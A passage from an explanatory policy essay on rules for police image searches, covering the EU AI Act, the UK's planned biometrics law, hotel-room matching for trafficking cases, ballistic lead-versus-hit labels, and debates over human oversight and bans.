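### The EU's limits on searching after the event

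Article 26(10) of the EU AI Act covers searches of recorded images for a person suspected or convicted of a crime. Police must get authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and subject to judicial review. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and delete the personal data linked to its use. Every search must be linked to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person.

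But police do not need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly connected to the offence. This is probably the most common kind of search. For example, police who have a clear video of an unknown burglar can search for a name without asking a judge. The exception is understandable, since a judge would have little to assess before anyone had a name. However, the authorisation rule would not have covered most of the searches that led to known wrongful arrests. For those searches, the main protections would be the human check and the ban on relying solely on the output.

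These provisions are not yet in force. The EU delayed them in July 2026 through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date for high-risk uses such as law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment kept the two-person check and its exception.

### Britain's present check and planned law

British police use two people for retrospective searches. After the operator reports a match, the investigating officer compares the images again and considers the other evidence, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. The officer knows the operator has found a match, so this second comparison is not blind. The arrangement is still sensible if the officer concentrates on corroboration, but inspectors found in 2026 that some officers did not.

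Police and the government have relied on this practice and on general laws. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office called these laws a "patchwork" of common law, data protection and human rights legislation, and conceded that the public could not always be confident that police would follow clear rules.

On 4 November 2026 the Home Office published the UK government's plans in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). A new statute would give police and other public bodies specific powers and duties. A single oversight body would take over and expand the work of existing regulators, and could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The Home Office also promised a statutory code of practice and independent tests of the technology for bias by age, gender and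 race. The government intends to put the framework in its Police Reform Bill, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), and the framework would apply in England and Wales.

In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans but asked which rules would go into the statute and which into the code, how anyone would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee has opened a wider inquiry into police technology, announced on 25 November in *New inquiry* (2026).

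The promised tests apply to the technology. The announcement does not mention testing the operators or specify what corroboration an investigator needs before an arrest. These are the main points to watch in the code of practice, because most of the problems the inspectors found were in what investigators did with a match.

### Which rules reach a hotel room

Most of these rules apply only to image searches based on a person's face or body, so they usually don't apply when investigators erase the victim from a photo and search for the hotel room.

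| Rule | Does it cover a hotel-room search? |
|---|---|
| Detroit settlement; Maryland, Washington and Utah laws | No, they cover face recognition |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14(5) and 26(10) | No, they cover biometric identification |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Possibly, if police made a fully automated decision that harmed someone |
| White House budget office memo | Possibly, if a federal agency used the result as a principal basis for a significant decision |
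| UK proposals | Unclear, because they extend to "similar technologies" |

The closest analysis of the AI Act is Solarczyk Krausová's *The EU AI Act and Criminal Justice*. She argues that software for finding objects in lawfully acquired pictures, such as a red jacket in 48 hours of video, is typically not high-risk because it helps an officer find information and does not materially influence the final legal outcome. She disagrees with Lorch, Scheler and Riess, who wrote in 2022 that forensic image analysis would generally be high-risk.

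Krausová's reasoning is more convincing for the jacket than for the hotel. An officer who finds a red jacket in a video can see at once that it is red. A hotel search selects a place police may visit, and the analyst often cannot tell from the pictures whether the hotel is the right branch. Her legal conclusion still seems correct for an ordinary hotel search, because the Act lists high-risk uses by type and none of the biometric uses applies to a room.

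Police tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence are also on the high-risk list. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) includes among its examples tools that check whether someone has altered a photograph or video. Software that only ranks hotels as possible matches does not evaluate reliability. Software that estimates how likely a hotel match is to be wrong comes closer, so a developer who adds this useful warning might bring the product under stricter rules. The guidelines are still a draft, and their examples are not exhaustive.

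The Law Enforcement Directive, an EU law on how police handle personal data, is broader because it applies whether or not biometrics are used. It generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person. In a hotel search, an analyst already chooses the match, and almost any real human involvement would probably take the search outside this rule.

In Britain, the consultation asked whether the new law should cover software that recognises clothing, belongings or vehicles. It gave hats, bags and cars as examples, but not hotel rooms. The legal reform group JUSTICE (2026) wants the law to cover police tools according to what they do, including any that identify, match or "infer information about" people. This definition would probably include a search that locates a trafficking victim from the wallpaper in her hotel room, because the search infers where she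 is. The government's plan leaves out Scotland, which already has a code that covers police images and recordings, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Commissioner welcomes plan for strengthened legal framework around Live Facial Recognition*. But the Scottish statute behind the code defines biometric data by a person's characteristics, which probably excludes an image of an empty room.

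NCMEC's status as a private nonprofit makes TraffickCam even harder to regulate. Rules for police forces or federal agencies may not apply to NCMEC's analysts, even though one appeals court has treated the organization as part of the government. The police who receive its leads must still follow the constitutional rules on warrants and arrests.

Extending the face rules to hotel rooms would not be enough, because rules for hotels need to deal with missed matches as well as false ones. In British tests, the police algorithm returned the right face in 99% of searches when that person was in the database, according to *Police use of facial recognition*. On the most realistic queries in Hotels-50K, the right hotel was among the first 100 results only 30% of the time. Solarczyk Krausová calls the equivalent failure in video searches "silent omission" and recommends repeating the search in different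 ways, combining several models and checking a random sample of what the software left out. A hotel analyst could similarly search with several crops of the photograph and with a second network before recording no match.

### A model from ballistics

NIBIN, the US government's ballistic-image network, compares images of the marks that guns leave on cartridge cases and distinguishes "leads" from "hits". A possible link between two shootings is a lead after a trained technician or an examiner has reviewed the images on screen. It becomes a hit only when a firearms examiner confirms it, normally by comparing the actual cartridge cases under a microscope. The same distinction would suit hotel image matches well.

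The examiner goes back to the physical evidence, which contains details that the database image may not show. The equivalent for a hotel match is to visit the hotel, rather than look again at the same photographs. An agency could therefore call a match an unconfirmed room lead, and call it "confirmed" only after someone had photographed the room and found a feature that other branches would not share, such as a burn on the desk.

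The labels would help a detective who knew nothing about image search, since "unconfirmed" is hard to mistake for an identification. They would not be enough alone, as Detroit's 2019 policy showed, and would work better if a supervisor had to refuse any warrant request that presented an unconfirmed lead as an identification of the hotel.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that policies like these often depend on oversight that people cannot provide. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prohibited fully automated decisions, required that a person be able to overrule the algorithm, or required "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people could perform this oversight. People often miss an algorithm's errors, and when they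 overrule it, they often make the decision worse.

He also makes a political objection, that an agency can adopt a flawed algorithm and point to the person who checks it as a reason not to worry. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person, who may never have had a realistic chance of catching the mistake. Britain's response to the bias in its police database closely fits this description, because officials relied on operators to catch the errors without showing how many they caught.

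Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, rather than simply remove the human. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that there is evidence people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. For a hotel search, the evidence on oversight would have to come from a test of analysts like the one described earlier.

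The experiments on faces support much of his argument. But his objection is weaker for hotel software, whose first result is wrong so often that even a mediocre analyst prevents many wrong visits. Some trained people, such as fingerprint examiners, can also keep false matches rare, though they miss many real ones.

### Regulation or prohibition

Supporters of regulation can accept most of Green's evidence and still defend combining a trained reviewer with corroborating evidence, because a detective can find out that a suspect was at work 300 miles away without being good at comparing faces. The ICO's *Information Commissioner’s response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate, transparent and subject to effective safeguards. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework*, recommends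 putting general rules in a statute and detailed ones in secondary legislation, which a government can update more easily as the technology changes.

This defence depends on police looking for corroboration. Most of the American departments that the *Washington Post* examined had made arrests without it. Detroit's settlement is the best attempt so far to deal with this problem, because it combines a specific rule with paperwork, two supervisors and a court that can enforce it. The court's power lasts only four years, so it will be harder to ensure that police follow the rule after 2028.

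Other groups want to ban at least some uses. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, prefers a model inspired by the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses and regulates others. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint letter in June 2026 on the protections they considered the minimum. The ACLU negotiated Detroit's rules but still calls police face recognition "deeply problematic" in any form.

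The case for a ban is strongest where even correct matches cause harm. A perfectly accurate system would let police identify everyone at a protest, and checking the matches carefully would not prevent that. Advocates of a ban also point out that errors disproportionately affect Black people, and that a ban is easier to understand than a long list of conditions.

Bans also have enforcement problems. San Francisco banned police use of face recognition in 2019, but the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers there and in Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Legislators also tend to make exceptions for the kind of crime that hotel searches address. Vermont banned police use in 2020, then allowed it in 2021 for some investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. The AI Act generally prohibits live face recognition by police in public places but permits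 targeted searches for trafficking victims.

These exceptions suggest that few legislators would ban hotel matching in trafficking cases, and the arguments for a ban are weaker than they are for face matching. A room search does not scan a crowd or compare faces, and it has no obvious equivalent of the racial differences in face matching. But the misuse that TraffickCam's designers worry about is still a risk.

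Limiting the purposes of searches would address this risk better than a rule about reviewers, because a stalker wants a correct match. Maryland already restricts police face searches to a list of serious crimes that includes human trafficking, and a legislature could do the same for image searches of rooms. TraffickCam's operators currently limit access by choice. Raven's maker sells image searches of private homes to police, and none of the face-recognition laws described here would limit the crimes for which police use them.
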